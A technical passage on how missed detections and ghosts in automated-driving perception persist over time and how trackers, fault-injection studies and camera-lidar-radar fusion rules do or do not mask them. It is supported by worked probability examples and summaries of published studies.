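If the detector always misses one stopped car in a thousand, the probability is at least one in a thousand, which is 87 times the bound for ordinary scenes and ten times the combined bound. With a stopped car every 500 metres, that means a crash every 500 kilometres. Making the tracker wait 30 frames instead of nine would shrink $B$ to almost nothing but leave $q$ unchanged, because the tracker never receives a detection from which to start a track.

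Such cars would be hard to notice in the measured miss rate, because they add only a tenth of a percentage point to it and the confidence margin for ordinary scenes is 1.5 points wide. The rate is also the same whether the 77 missed frames came from 77 cars or from a few cars missed repeatedly.

At a miss rate of 6.7 percent, an approach of 55 frames contains 3.7 misses on average. Whether or not misses are independent, at most 3.7/14, or 26 percent, of approaches can contain 14 or more misses, because a larger share would raise the average above 3.7. The same measured rate is therefore compatible with 1 such approach in 87,000 and with 1 in 4, and only data on how misses cluster can narrow that range.

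### How long misses last in recorded drives

Oboril and colleagues also tested PointPillars on 25,200 lidar frames (1.4 hours) from the Lyft dataset. They looked for misses that could cause a severe collision if the car ahead were standing still and the vehicle behind it were driving at the speed limit. They found three, which lasted 17 frames in total. If misses at that rate were independent, two in a row would be expected only about once in 87 such recordings. At five frames a second, the three misses lasted 1.1 seconds on average, longer than the 0.9 seconds for which the tracker in the stopped-car case keeps a track. Three events are too few to estimate a distribution, but they are hard to reconcile with independent misses.

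Oboril and colleagues nevertheless count each frame as a new situation, which gives about 12 errors an hour, whereas counting events gives about two. They acknowledge the problem with an example in which 1,000 frames contain either one miss of 500 frames or 100 misses of five frames. The error rate is 0.5 in both cases, but a tracker that waits nine frames before dropping an object would bridge all the short misses and lose the object in the long one.

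Persistent misses also affect the tracker's estimate of whether an object still exists. Many trackers calculate this probability, and the standard formula assumes that misses are independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call this assumption unrealistic for complex detectors at high frame rates and give an example from a KITTI drive. A lidar detector loses a distant car ahead for three frames, probably because of the distance and because black surfaces absorb laser light. Suppose the tracker had put the probability that the car exists at 99.9 percent and assumes a 5 percent miss rate. Three independent misses multiply the odds of 999 to 1 by 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which leaves a probability of 0.11 even though the car is still there. If the tracker allows for misses that tend to persist, the probability is 0.875.

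To model this, Motro and Ghosh give each object a hidden "detectable" state that can switch on and off between frames. On ten KITTI drives, the change raised the standard tracking score by 0.2 points with a strong lidar detector, 1.3 with a weaker one and 0.8 with a camera and a sparse lidar combined. The gains are small, and the score does not measure missed braking.

Allowing for persistent ghosts helped far more, raising the score from 81.4 to 86.6 with the strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with the weaker one. In one scene, the weaker detector mistook a roadside group of a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles for a car for several frames. Each detection had a confidence of only about 0.15. Yet in a simplified calculation by Motro and Ghosh, a tracker that treats ghosts as independent assigns a 99.8 percent probability to a real object after four such detections. Confirmation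 rules that require several detections fail here because the error persists from frame to frame, which is also why coasting fails for an unusual car.

Misses also cluster by place. Ramanagopal and colleagues mapped the errors that their method found in recorded drives through Oxford, and several intersections had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. Under the binomial formula, doubling the miss rate from 5 to 10 percent raises the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames about 2,000-fold, from 4 in 10 million to 8 in 10,000. An average over the whole city therefore understates the risk at the intersections with high error rates.

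Conditions can also change during a single approach. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) includes a real drive at 10 mph towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person. The detector was highly confident at first, then lost the sign intermittently. Misses that start late in an approach leave less time for recovery. When another road user hides an object completely, the length of the miss depends on traffic, not the detector. *BeyondSight* (2026), a driving model designed to remember hidden road users, recalled fewer of them the longer they had been out of view and kept more estimates of objects that were no longer there.

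### The same scenario with a camera

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the stopped-car scenario with a camera detector, YOLOv5. They wanted readable rules describing the conditions in which the detector is unreliable. Their test images come from BDD100k, a driving dataset with labels for weather, type of scene and time of day. Their algorithm sorted the training images into ten groups by these labels and by image properties such as brightness and contrast. The detector was unreliable in two groups, one of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights and the other of city streets under an overcast daytime sky. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the conditions in which the vehicle may use the detector.

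This is evidence that misses cluster by condition, which bears directly on whether they are independent. Darkness or an overcast sky usually lasts for the whole approach to a stopped car, so all 55 frames share it. Excluding the worst conditions removes part of the correlation, but not the part that comes from an unusual car in good light.

For the remaining conditions, Salvi and colleagues put the miss rate at 23 percent, including a confidence margin. They multiplied it by the same 0.22 percent for encounters with stopped cars and obtained 5.1 in 10,000 per frame, about 2,300 times the figure of Salay and colleagues. Most of the difference arises because Salvi and colleagues state the rule of nine plus five misses but calculate with the single-frame miss rate, where Salay and colleagues used the probability of a sequence of misses. Taken literally, the result is a crash in almost one of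 every four approaches to a stopped car.

At a miss rate this high, leaving out the binomial step makes the estimate less cautious, even though it gives the tracker no credit. With $p = 0.23$, the binomial formula gives a 38 percent probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, more than the 23 percent that replaced it. The 23 percent is also doubtful as a miss rate for stopped cars. Results from a later test in the same paper imply that the detector made a hazardous miss in only about half a percent of the validation images, so the higher figure may include many objects that were not in the vehicle's way.

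In that later test, Salvi and colleagues used their rules as a monitor that warns when the detector is likely to fail. The monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. They argue that there was little left to gain once they had excluded the bad conditions, but roughly a dozen hazardous misses among about 2,300 images are too few to tell whether they are right. How long a miss lasted also cannot be measured from single images.

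### Models in which errors depend on time

A simple way to represent persistence is a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", in which the probability of the next state depends on the current one. The opening example with its 80 percent is a chain of this kind. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used such a chain to feed artificial misses to Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulation. They set the overall share of missed frames and the average length of a miss separately, with lengths of up to 10 seconds. They reasoned that losing an object for one long interval may matter more than the average error over the same period.

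Those settings were invented, but Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) estimated theirs from data in *PEM*. They ran Apollo's perception software on the 1,000 recorded scenes of nuScenes, compared its object list with the human labels and counted how often each object passed from detected to missed and back. They fitted a separate chain for each combination of distance, direction and degree of occlusion, so a distant, half-hidden car can have longer gaps in detection than a near one in plain view. Because they modelled the software's final output, they counted only the misses that its later stages did not mask. In each simulation run, they recorded the longest interval without a detection, which is much closer to what a safety argument needs than a miss rate is.

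The method has two weaknesses for the stopped-car question. Because nuScenes has two labels a second, the fitted chain moves in half-second steps, which are too coarse to resolve an interruption of 0.48 seconds. The chain also ignores how long a run of misses has lasted. If a miss follows a miss 80 percent of the time, the chain still puts the probability of another miss at 80 percent after 50 misses, but for a car unlike anything in the training data it should be close to 100 percent. Separate chains for distance and occlusion capture some of these differences between objects, but not an odd shape or surface.

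Verification researchers, who compute the probability of a crash from a mathematical model of the vehicle, make a similar simplification. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) models an automatic emergency brake that uses the camera detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. The detection probability depends on the vehicle's state, and each state has a range of probabilities wide enough to cover both the limited data and the variation within the state. The paper proves that, with high probability, the resulting estimate does not understate the risk of a crash. But the model links successive misses only through the vehicle's state, so two cars at the same distance get the same range of detection probabilities even if the detector cannot see one of them.

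*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) bounds the probability of an error over a changing sequence of environmental conditions, such as a drive that passes in and out of bad weather. The bound allows for errors that cluster under particular conditions, but it assumes that the current condition and state fully determine how likely each perception output is. This rules out persistent differences between one car and the next.

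The direct alternative is to count objects instead of frames. A team films many approaches to different stopped cars and records the longest run of misses in each. If no run in $n$ approaches is long enough to be hazardous, the team can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true share of approaches with a hazardous run is below about $3/n$. Showing that the share is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 different cars, and supporting the bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At one stopped car every 500 metres and 40 km/h, 30,000 approaches take about 375 hours of driving, which is modest for a test fleet. Labelling is harder, because a person or another sensor has to find the stopped cars that the detector never reported.

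## How often an injected error changes what the vehicle does

The tracker does not mask long runs of missed detections, but the planner and the controls may still compensate for them, and in many scenes they do not matter. Engineers test the whole chain by fault injection, in which they corrupt a value inside a running system, usually in simulation, and observe what the vehicle does. These experiments measure the masking rate, the share of component errors after which the vehicle still behaves safely.

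A masking rate is an average. Let $m(e,s)$ be the probability that the vehicle stays safe when error $e$ occurs in scene $s$, and let $w(e,s)$ be the share of all counted errors that are of this kind and fall in this scene. Then

$$M = \sum_{e,s} w(e,s)\, m(e,s)$$

The vehicle determines $m$, and the experimenter sets $w$ by choosing which errors to inject and where. Two careful experiments on the same car can therefore produce very different masking rates. On the road, $w$ depends on how often the component makes each error in each scene, which developers rarely know.

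The rate also includes cases that are not masking in the strict sense, namely harmless errors and those in which the car wrongly speeds up and then brakes in time. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) described an early fault injector for whole vehicles and proposed finer measures, such as traffic violations per kilometre and the time between an injection and the resulting violation. That time is how long the rest of the system has to correct the error. The results were preliminary, and a single end-to-end network drove the car, so there was no tracker between the corrupted image and the controls.

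### Random faults and chosen faults

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues used another tool, DriveFI, to test two industrial driving systems in simulation, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. They flipped bits in the graphics processor's calculations or overwrote a software module's output, for example by deleting an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum. They counted a hazard when the car came within a metre of the nearest object in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the middle of its lane.

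Jha and colleagues made about 5,000 random injections over several weeks, and none produced a hazard. In 2,400 of these runs, they flipped bits while DriveAV was driving. About 1.9 percent of the flips changed a throttle, brake or steering command, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35 percent crashed or froze the driving software. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle these failures, so the finding of no hazards assumes that a backup would have worked in about 176 runs. They attribute the masking to frequent recalculation, which replaces a corrupted value before it has much effect, to the filters in fusion and control, and to the many scenes in which nothing is near the car.

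To find the exceptions, they listed 41 kinds of corruption for each of the 2,400 scenes (camera frames) in a driving scenario, which gave 98,400 candidate faults per scenario. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days. Instead, they used a Bayesian network that models how each module's output causally affects the next module and the car's motion. For each candidate, the network predicted how the car would be moving one step after the fault. From this they calculated a safety margin, the free distance around the car minus its stopping distance, and selected the faults that would reduce a positive margin to zero or less. The search took less than four hours and found 561 such faults in three Apollo scenarios. In simulation, 460 of these caused hazards, all in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

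The published counts give very different masking rates, depending on which errors go into the average:

| Errors counted | Number | Hazards | Masking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random injections | about 5,000 | 0 | 100% |
| All candidate faults in the three scenarios | 295,200 | at least 460 | at most 99.84% |
| Candidate faults in the 68 critical scenes | 2,788 | at least 460 | at most 83.5% |
| Faults chosen by the causal model | 561 | 460 | 18.0% |

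The figures for the candidate faults are limits because nobody simulated the faults that the model passed over.

Finding no hazard in 5,000 random injections implies, with 95 percent confidence, a hazard rate below about 0.06 percent. Among the candidate faults, the rate was at least 0.16 percent. The two figures are compatible because a confidence limit holds only for the mix of faults, scenes and software that produced it. An engineer who applied the 0.06 percent limit to Apollo's module outputs would underestimate the risk by a factor of at least 2.6, even if errors were spread evenly across all scenes.

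The critical scenes were the moments when a pedestrian first entered the object list, when the car started to brake, and when it turned without a vehicle ahead to follow. One scenario had no other vehicle in the car's lane and contained no critical scenes. A learned detector is most likely to have trouble with a pedestrian who has just come into view, so its errors may concentrate in the scenes where the system masks the fewest errors.

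The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs in the chain. The throttle command accounted for 24 percent of the 561 faults, the input to the speed and steering controller for 18 percent, and the obstacle class after sensor fusion for 15 percent. The model never selected the camera-only object class, which fusion can still correct.

Masking also differed between the two systems. When Jha and colleagues corrupted outputs for 10 to 100 frames in a row, deleted lanes and obstacles reduced Apollo's safety margins but not DriveAV's. DriveAV has an additional network that detects drivable space, so it can avoid an obstacle missing from the object list. Masking also depended on timing. In one run the car made up for 30 corrupted throttle commands by braking, but in another the 30 commands came too late for it to stop.

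The faults in these 2019 experiments are mostly momentary computing faults that set a value to an extreme. A learned detector makes different errors, some of them persistent, so later experiments inject perception errors directly.

### Errors in the object list

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered what a simulated car perceived of the traffic, just before this information reached the controller. The car had to cross a road without traffic lights, through a gap between five cars that had the right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. The researchers ran the crossing 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with one of six kinds of error: missed cars, ghosts, a blind region, a delay, a rotated view or wrong distances.

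Injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09. The regression figures imply that about 1.3 percent of normal runs and 3.9 percent of runs with injection switched on ended in a collision. This doesn't mean that 96 percent of errors were masked, because many runs with injection switched on contained no error. In half of the test conditions, the simulator randomly determined at the start of each run whether an error would be present throughout, with a probability between 1 and 50 percent. The probability averaged 18 percent, so about four in five of these runs had no injected error. If those error-free runs had collisions at the normal rate, about a fifth of the runs with an injected error ended in a collision, and the masking rate was closer to 80 percent. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors actually occurred.

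In the other half of the conditions, the simulator decided at random in every control cycle, about 69 times a second, whether to inject an error, which scattered brief errors over the whole run. Both methods corrupted the same share of cycles on average. Scattered errors raised the collision rate by about 1.7 percentage points, while persistent errors, which were concentrated in a few runs, raised it by about 3.5.

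The effect of an error also depended on the scene and on the size of the error. Hiding or inventing the first of the five cars multiplied the odds of a collision by about six, while doing the same with the third car cut them to a quarter. Rotating the perceived scene by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by seven, but rotating it to the left had no clear effect. Nascimento and colleagues suspect that this is because the cross traffic came from the left. A 0.29-second delay had no clear effect on collisions, but a 0.58-second delay tripled the odds. In the *AVFI* tests, violations also increased with delay, up to two seconds.

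The experiment covers one junction and one simple controller that looks for a gap. The injected errors enter after perception, so no tracker or second sensor can mask them. An injected miss therefore corresponds to a missed detection that those stages failed to mask.

The results for passing distance need caution. With injection, the car passed the nearest vehicle at an average of 7.02 metres instead of 8.62 metres, and the reduction was almost as large at an error probability of 1 percent as at 50 percent. For persistent errors the mean reduction was 1.73 metres. If only 18 percent of those runs contained an error, the distance in those with an error would have had to fall by an average of 9.5 metres, which is more than the normal distance. Something else must have differed between the runs with and without injection. It does not seem to have affected the collision figures much, since collisions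 were no more frequent than normal at error probabilities of 1 and 5 percent.

### Random samples and searched-for errors

Testing with random errors can also make a planner look safer than it is. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), a team at the British company Five AI built a driving system from a camera and lidar detector, a Kalman tracker and one of two planners. They trained a statistical model of the detector's errors on recorded drives, drew 100 random samples of errors from it for each of five simulated scenarios, and adjusted the system's settings until none of the samples caused a collision.

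By the rule of three, zero collisions in 100 runs puts the collision rate below about 3 percent, or one in every 33 left turns, with 95 percent confidence. The actual evidence is weaker because the team used the absence of collisions to choose the settings, and new samples might have produced collisions.

The team then searched for errors that caused a collision while keeping the detector's score as high as possible, and found some in all five scenarios. In the left turn, one missed detection out of 390 caused a collision when combined with position errors averaging 6 centimetres. When the vehicle was overtaking a parked vehicle, it took two misses out of 341 and position errors averaging 21 centimetres. When it was following a car in the same lane, the search found no collision with fewer than 63 misses out of 473 detections. The same tracker and detector could therefore mask far more errors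 in some manoeuvres than in others.

It is unclear how often such errors would occur on the road. Small random changes to a dangerous set of errors usually made the car drive safely again, so each set is dangerous only within a narrow range of values. But under the error model, nearly all of these sets were more likely than at least 95 percent of the detector's ordinary outputs. The overall frequency depends on the total probability of all dangerous sets, which the team had no way to calculate, so they concluded that they could not show whether that total was above or below a given safety threshold.

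A high masking rate for random errors does not bound the masking rate for the worst ones. A safety case needs the probability of the dangerous errors, which requires both a search for those errors and a trustworthy model of how often each one occurs.

### Deliberate errors against the detector and the tracker

Attack studies are a severe test of masking because attackers choose errors to do damage. Researchers had designed stickers and patterns that make a detector miss a stop sign, but had measured their success one frame at a time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how such attacks would affect the behavior of the whole car.

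They printed signs with the published patterns, filmed them on a real road and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. In simulation, they dropped detections at those rates and passed the rest to a Kalman tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers. The five combinations of attack and detector hid the sign in about 45 percent of frames on average and in up to 71 percent, but the simulated car never drove past the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The detectors still found the sign often enough for the tracker to be following it before the car had to brake.

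Wang, Luo and colleagues then made new versions of the attacks that took the whole vehicle into account. The violation rate rose from zero to about 70 percent on average, but detector performance changed much less. With YOLO v5, for example, the share of frames in which the attack hid the object rose from 41 to 62 percent, while at 35 mph the car went from always stopping to never stopping. Average detector performance is a poor guide to what the vehicle does because the tracker compensates for nearly all misses up to a threshold and almost none beyond it.

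The earlier result of no violations also depended on how hard the car braked. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 still had no effect when the car braked at 6 metres per second squared. When it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, the same attack caused violations in 20 percent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 percent with another. Stopping from 35 mph takes about 20 metres with the harder braking and about 36 with the gentler, so a car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where the detector is less reliable. In tests of an earlier attack that hides pedestrians, also with YOLO v5, the car hit the pedestrian in none of the runs at 25 mph, 10 percent at 30 mph and 60 percent at 35 mph.

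Each combination of attack and speed had only ten runs, so a result of no violations is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent. The simulator also dropped each detection independently of the previous one, whereas real misses tend to cluster, which would make losing the sign more likely. The finding that the original attacks were harmless is therefore less secure than the finding that the new ones were dangerous. The 2025 simulations extended whole-vehicle tests to lidar, with attacks that hid the vehicle ahead.

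A tracker can also be the weak point. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) altered 20 video clips, recorded at 30 frames a second, and ran them through a detector and a Kalman tracker. With the recommended settings, the tracker deletes a track after 60 missed frames and confirms a new one after six detections. An attacker who tries to hide a car therefore has to fool the detector in 60 frames in a row before the tracker drops it. An attack that works in 98 percent of frames, independently each time, would succeed only about 30 percent of the time.

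When Jia and colleagues altered three frames, errors aimed at the detector alone succeeded in at most 25 percent of cases, while errors aimed at the tracker succeeded in nearly 100 percent. If the detector misses a car, the tracker fills the gap. The errors aimed at the tracker instead gave it false positions, which it treated as the car's own motion. The settings that mask missed detections then prolonged the damage, because the tracker could keep the false track for up to two seconds and took 0.2 seconds to confirm the real car as a new object.

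No vehicle braked or steered in this experiment, and the alterations were digital. An alteration counted as successful if the tracker no longer matched the real car to its original track, which could lead to a hazard but is not one itself. The result is from 2019, but the classical tracking cycle it concerns is still in common use.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Researchers studying an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways put a network's measured error rates into a mathematical model of the aircraft, instead of injecting errors and observing the outcome as in the studies of cars. The network, TaxiNet, uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a controller steers accordingly. The model contains no tracker, so a wrong estimate immediately affects the steering, and the only protection is that later images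 may correct it.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, measured the network on 11,108 images and sorted its estimates into a few classes. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

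They did the same for the distance from the centreline, which the network classified correctly in 62 percent of images. They then modelled the aircraft as a Markov chain. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random with these probabilities, the controller turns the aircraft or keeps it straight, and the aircraft moves to its next position. A program computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

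Two steps of the calculation show how feedback masks errors. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and heads straight has a 39 percent probability of turning needlessly after the first image (27 percent to the right, 12 percent to the left). After a needless right turn, the probability that it turns further right after the next image and exceeds the heading limit is 3.7 percent. After a needless left turn, it almost never exceeds the limit at the next step, because the network recognises a left heading very reliably. The probability of exceeding the limit within two steps is therefore about 1 percent.

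Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the network's internal activity and tends to reject images for which the estimate is poor. About 82 percent of images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it stops the aircraft. On the same calculation, the guard cuts the two-step probability from 1 to about 0.4 percent. With a limit of ten failures, the probability in the model that the system stops the aircraft is about 3 in 100 million at each step, since $0.179^{10} \approx 3 \times 10^{-8}$.

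That last figure is plausible only if each new image is an independent random draw. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes this, and that conditions do not change. But an image taken a moment later shows the same light and markings, so if these caused the first failure, they will probably cause the next.

Earlier tests of the Boeing system support this concern. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) searched a flight simulator for environmental conditions that made the aircraft deviate far from the centreline. In some of these conditions, the aircraft left the runway. Retraining the network on the results eliminated several of these failures. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) computes the set of starting positions from which the aircraft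 fails. The size of this set depended strongly on where along the runway the aircraft started, and the controller was particularly unsafe near the runway's edge. The 2025 work on scenario-based verification allows conditions to change along a route.

Even over two steps, the result depends heavily on the assumption about successive images. If whatever misled the network in the first image misled it in the same way in the second, the aircraft would repeat every needless turn. With the same error rates for the first image, the probability of exceeding the heading limit within two steps would then be 39 percent instead of 1 percent.

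## How sensor fusion absorbs one sensor's errors

Tracking cannot mask a persistent error, because the next frame from the same sensor contains the same error. Fusion adds a different physical measurement of the same object at the same moment. Black paint that absorbs laser light may hide a stopped car from the lidar throughout the approach, while the camera records the car clearly in every frame. Fusion can mask such a miss if the second sensor measures what the first one got wrong and the fusion step gives that sensor's measurement enough weight.

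### Raw data, features and object lists

Engineers can combine sensors before detection, in the middle of it or after it.

Raw-data fusion merges the sensor readings before any detector runs, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the camera pixel it projects onto. A single detector then works on the coloured points and can combine faint evidence from both sensors. Suppose the prior odds that a pedestrian is standing at some spot are 1 to 4, and each sensor picks up a faint signal that is three times as likely with a pedestrian there as without. One signal raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent. Both together, if they are independent, raise the odds to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. With a reporting threshold of 50 percent, two separate detectors would each report nothing, so a later stage that merged their outputs would miss the pedestrian. A detector working on the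 combined data would report the pedestrian.

Feature fusion happens inside a neural network. Most of the experiments below test BEVFusion, a widely used network of this type. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. One sub-network turns the camera images into features, which are arrays of numbers describing what is at each place, and another does the same for the lidar points. A camera does not measure distance, so the network estimates for every pixel how likely each of a set of distances is, and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in those proportions. The camera and lidar features then form two overhead maps of the same area. The network stacks these maps, and further layers merge them and compensate for small misalignments before the final layers output boxes. Faint evidence from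 the two sensors can still add up, as in raw-data fusion. However, the relative weight of camera and lidar depends on millions of learned parameters, so engineers cannot read it off.

Object-list fusion starts after each sensor has produced its own detections. The software matches the boxes from different sensors, much as a tracker matches boxes to tracks, and applies a rule to decide which objects are real. This discards faint evidence, but an engineer can still see each sensor's detections, count its misses and inspect the rule.

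### Duplicate and complementary sensors

Two sensors that cover the same stretch of road do not necessarily back each other up. If the lidar places an object 40 metres ahead and the camera identifies it as a cyclist, each sensor provides information the other does not. If the camera mistakes the cyclist for a pedestrian, the lidar's distance measurement cannot correct the error.

Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020), in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, use the term "incomplete redundancy" for systems in which each sensor has a certain responsibility and contributes a subset of the information. The safety argument has to show that the subsets, suitably combined, meet a requirement for the whole system. The paper notes that a driver assistance system can switch itself off when it fails because a human driver takes over. A highly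 automated car has no such fallback, so its sensors need redundancy. It is hard to specify how much, because the sensors overlap only in part and their performance changes with the surroundings.

For the stopped car, the overlap looks roughly like this:

| What the planner needs | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| That something is there | Detects it, if the light is adequate | Detects it, unless the surface absorbs laser light | Often cannot separate a stationary car from the background |
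| What it is | Best source | Rough guess from the shape | Very little |
| How far away it is | Estimate only | Measures it | Measures it |
| How fast it moves | From successive frames | Usually from successive frames | Measures it directly |

All three sensors can detect that an object exists, but essentially only the camera can identify its class. The camera performs worse at night, so there may then be no usable source for the object's class. A hazard analysis that grants masking credit for "three sensors" therefore has to specify which errors they mask and in which conditions.

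Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, also conclude that engineers should judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. They add that a car can keep a capability overall but lose it on one side, for example when the only sensor covering the left rear fails. The redundancy a car needs also depends on what it must do after a fault, since a car that only has to come to a controlled stop needs less than one that has to keep driving. Their calculations use invented values for a generic vehicle, so the paper's checklist is more useful than its numbers.

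The trade publication Electronics360 describes a case in which a second sensor did not provide redundancy. A Tesla Model S did not recognise a light-coloured lorry crossing the road as an obstacle. The car had radar, but its perception system was not fully set up to use the radar in place of the camera.

### Either, both, or two out of three

Where sensors overlap, the rule for combining their reports determines which errors are removed. For example, suppose two sensors fail independently, and each misses a car in 1 percent of the frames that contain one and reports a car that isn't there in 1 percent of the frames of empty road.

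If the system accepts a report from either sensor, it misses the car only when both do, which happens in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent of frames. But a ghost from either sensor now gets through, and at least one of them reports a ghost in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent of frames. If the system requires both sensors to agree, the figures swap. With a third sensor of the same quality and a rule that any two must agree, the system errs when two or three sensors err, with probability

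$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.0003 \quad \text{for } p = 0.01$$

| Rule | Misses | Ghosts | Ghost frames per hour of empty road, at 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 360 |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 716 |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 11 |

The ghost figure for requiring both sensors to agree is an upper limit, because two ghosts count as agreement only if they appear in the same place. Whichever fusion rule is used, a tracker's confirmation rule would remove many of the remaining brief ghosts. All the figures depend on the sensors failing independently, which a later section examines.

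With only two sensors, a designer has to choose between reducing missed obstacles and reducing false detections, but the choice can differ from one action to another. A car can ease off the accelerator when either sensor reports an obstacle, because easing off for a false detection does little harm, and brake fully only when both report one.

Two-out-of-three voting avoids the choice but needs a third sensor. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road. They prefer two-out-of-three voting because a single false detection can cause neither a missed reaction nor a false one. In their illustration, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate miss probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, which gives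 the voter a miss probability of about 1 in 90,000.

Voting works less well when the sensors differ greatly in quality. If the best sensor misses 0.1 percent of cars and the other two miss 5 percent each, independently, then two-out-of-three voting misses 0.26 percent. That is worse than using the best sensor alone, because the two weak sensors outvote it whenever both miss the car.

### When the sensors disagree

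When sensors conflict, arbitration determines the system's estimate. It can use a voting rule, which ignores how reliable each sensor is, or a probabilistic rule, which weights each sensor's report by its reliability.

If a sensor misses 1 percent of cars and reports a ghost in 1 percent of cases where no car is there, a report is 99 times as likely with a car present as without. Each report therefore multiplies the odds of a car by 0.99/0.01 = 99, and each silence divides them by 99. If one sensor reports a car and an equally good one does not, the two cancel and leave the odds unchanged. If the camera reports a car and both lidar and radar are silent, the odds fall to 1/99 of their starting value. Starting from odds of 1 to 10, the probability of a car drops to about 0.1 percent, and the system discards the camera's report.

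This is right if misses are equally rare for all three sensors, which is not the case for a stationary car. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar algorithms sometimes struggle to tell static objects from the background, so both may miss the same one. Suppose radar and lidar each miss half of the stopped cars of a certain kind. Each non-detection then divides the odds of a car by only 0.99/0.5, or about 2, and the camera's report outweighs both. From the same starting odds, the probability of a car rises to 72 percent. The system accepts the camera's correct report only if it uses miss rates that fit the situation, and nobody has measured those rates for unusual objects.

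A plain majority vote makes no such allowance. Berk et al. (2017) simplify fusion to majority voting to estimate how much test driving a multi-sensor system needs, and their model counts a perception failure whenever more than half of the sensors make an unacceptable error. If radar and lidar both miss the stopped car in the same 4 percent of approaches, a two-out-of-three vote misses it in at least 4 percent, even with a perfect camera.

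The BMW design reduces this problem by voting on the manoeuvre instead of the object. Radar, camera and lidar each have their own complete channel, with a tracker and a check of whether the car is keeping a safe distance. A channel requests emergency braking if the distance is too short, and the car brakes when two of the three channels request it. This avoids the need to match boxes, and a channel that places the stopped car a metre too far away can still vote correctly.

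Beside these three, a fourth channel fuses all the sensors and does the ordinary driving. The voter steps in only if the fused channel does not respond enough. A stopped car that only the camera detects is outvoted, but the fused channel may still brake for it. The voter can add braking but cannot cancel it, so the car still slows if the fused channel detects an object that isn't there. Werling and colleagues present a simplified version of the design. The production system, for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, is slightly more complicated.

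Some newer networks learn which sensors to rely on. *SARFusion* (2026) selects a camera branch, a lidar branch or a fused branch for each candidate object, using an estimate of each sensor's reliability across the whole scene and evidence about the individual object. Using both helps because darkness and weather usually affect everything in view, while occlusion, distance and sparse lidar points may affect one car and not its neighbour. Such a network could in principle rely on the camera alone, even when the lidar disagrees. But the selection is itself learned, so the network can choose the wrong branch for an object unlike those in its training data.

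### Fused networks that depend on one sensor

Experiments with degraded data show that a fused network relies more on some sensors than others, even without an explicit rule. Kumar and colleagues tested BEVFusion on nuScenes after training on clean data only. They blurred patches of the camera images to simulate dirt and deleted lidar points at random to simulate bad weather. Their main score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100, rising as a detector finds more real objects and falling as it reports more objects that aren't there.

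| Input | Intact | Camera soiled | 90% of lidar points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Camera and lidar fused | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

Fusion masked most of the camera's problems. The fused network lost 2.8 points, while the camera-only version lost 14.7. With 90 percent of the lidar points removed, the fused network lost 18.4 points but still scored well above either a clean camera or the thinned lidar alone, so each sensor improved on what the other could do by itself.

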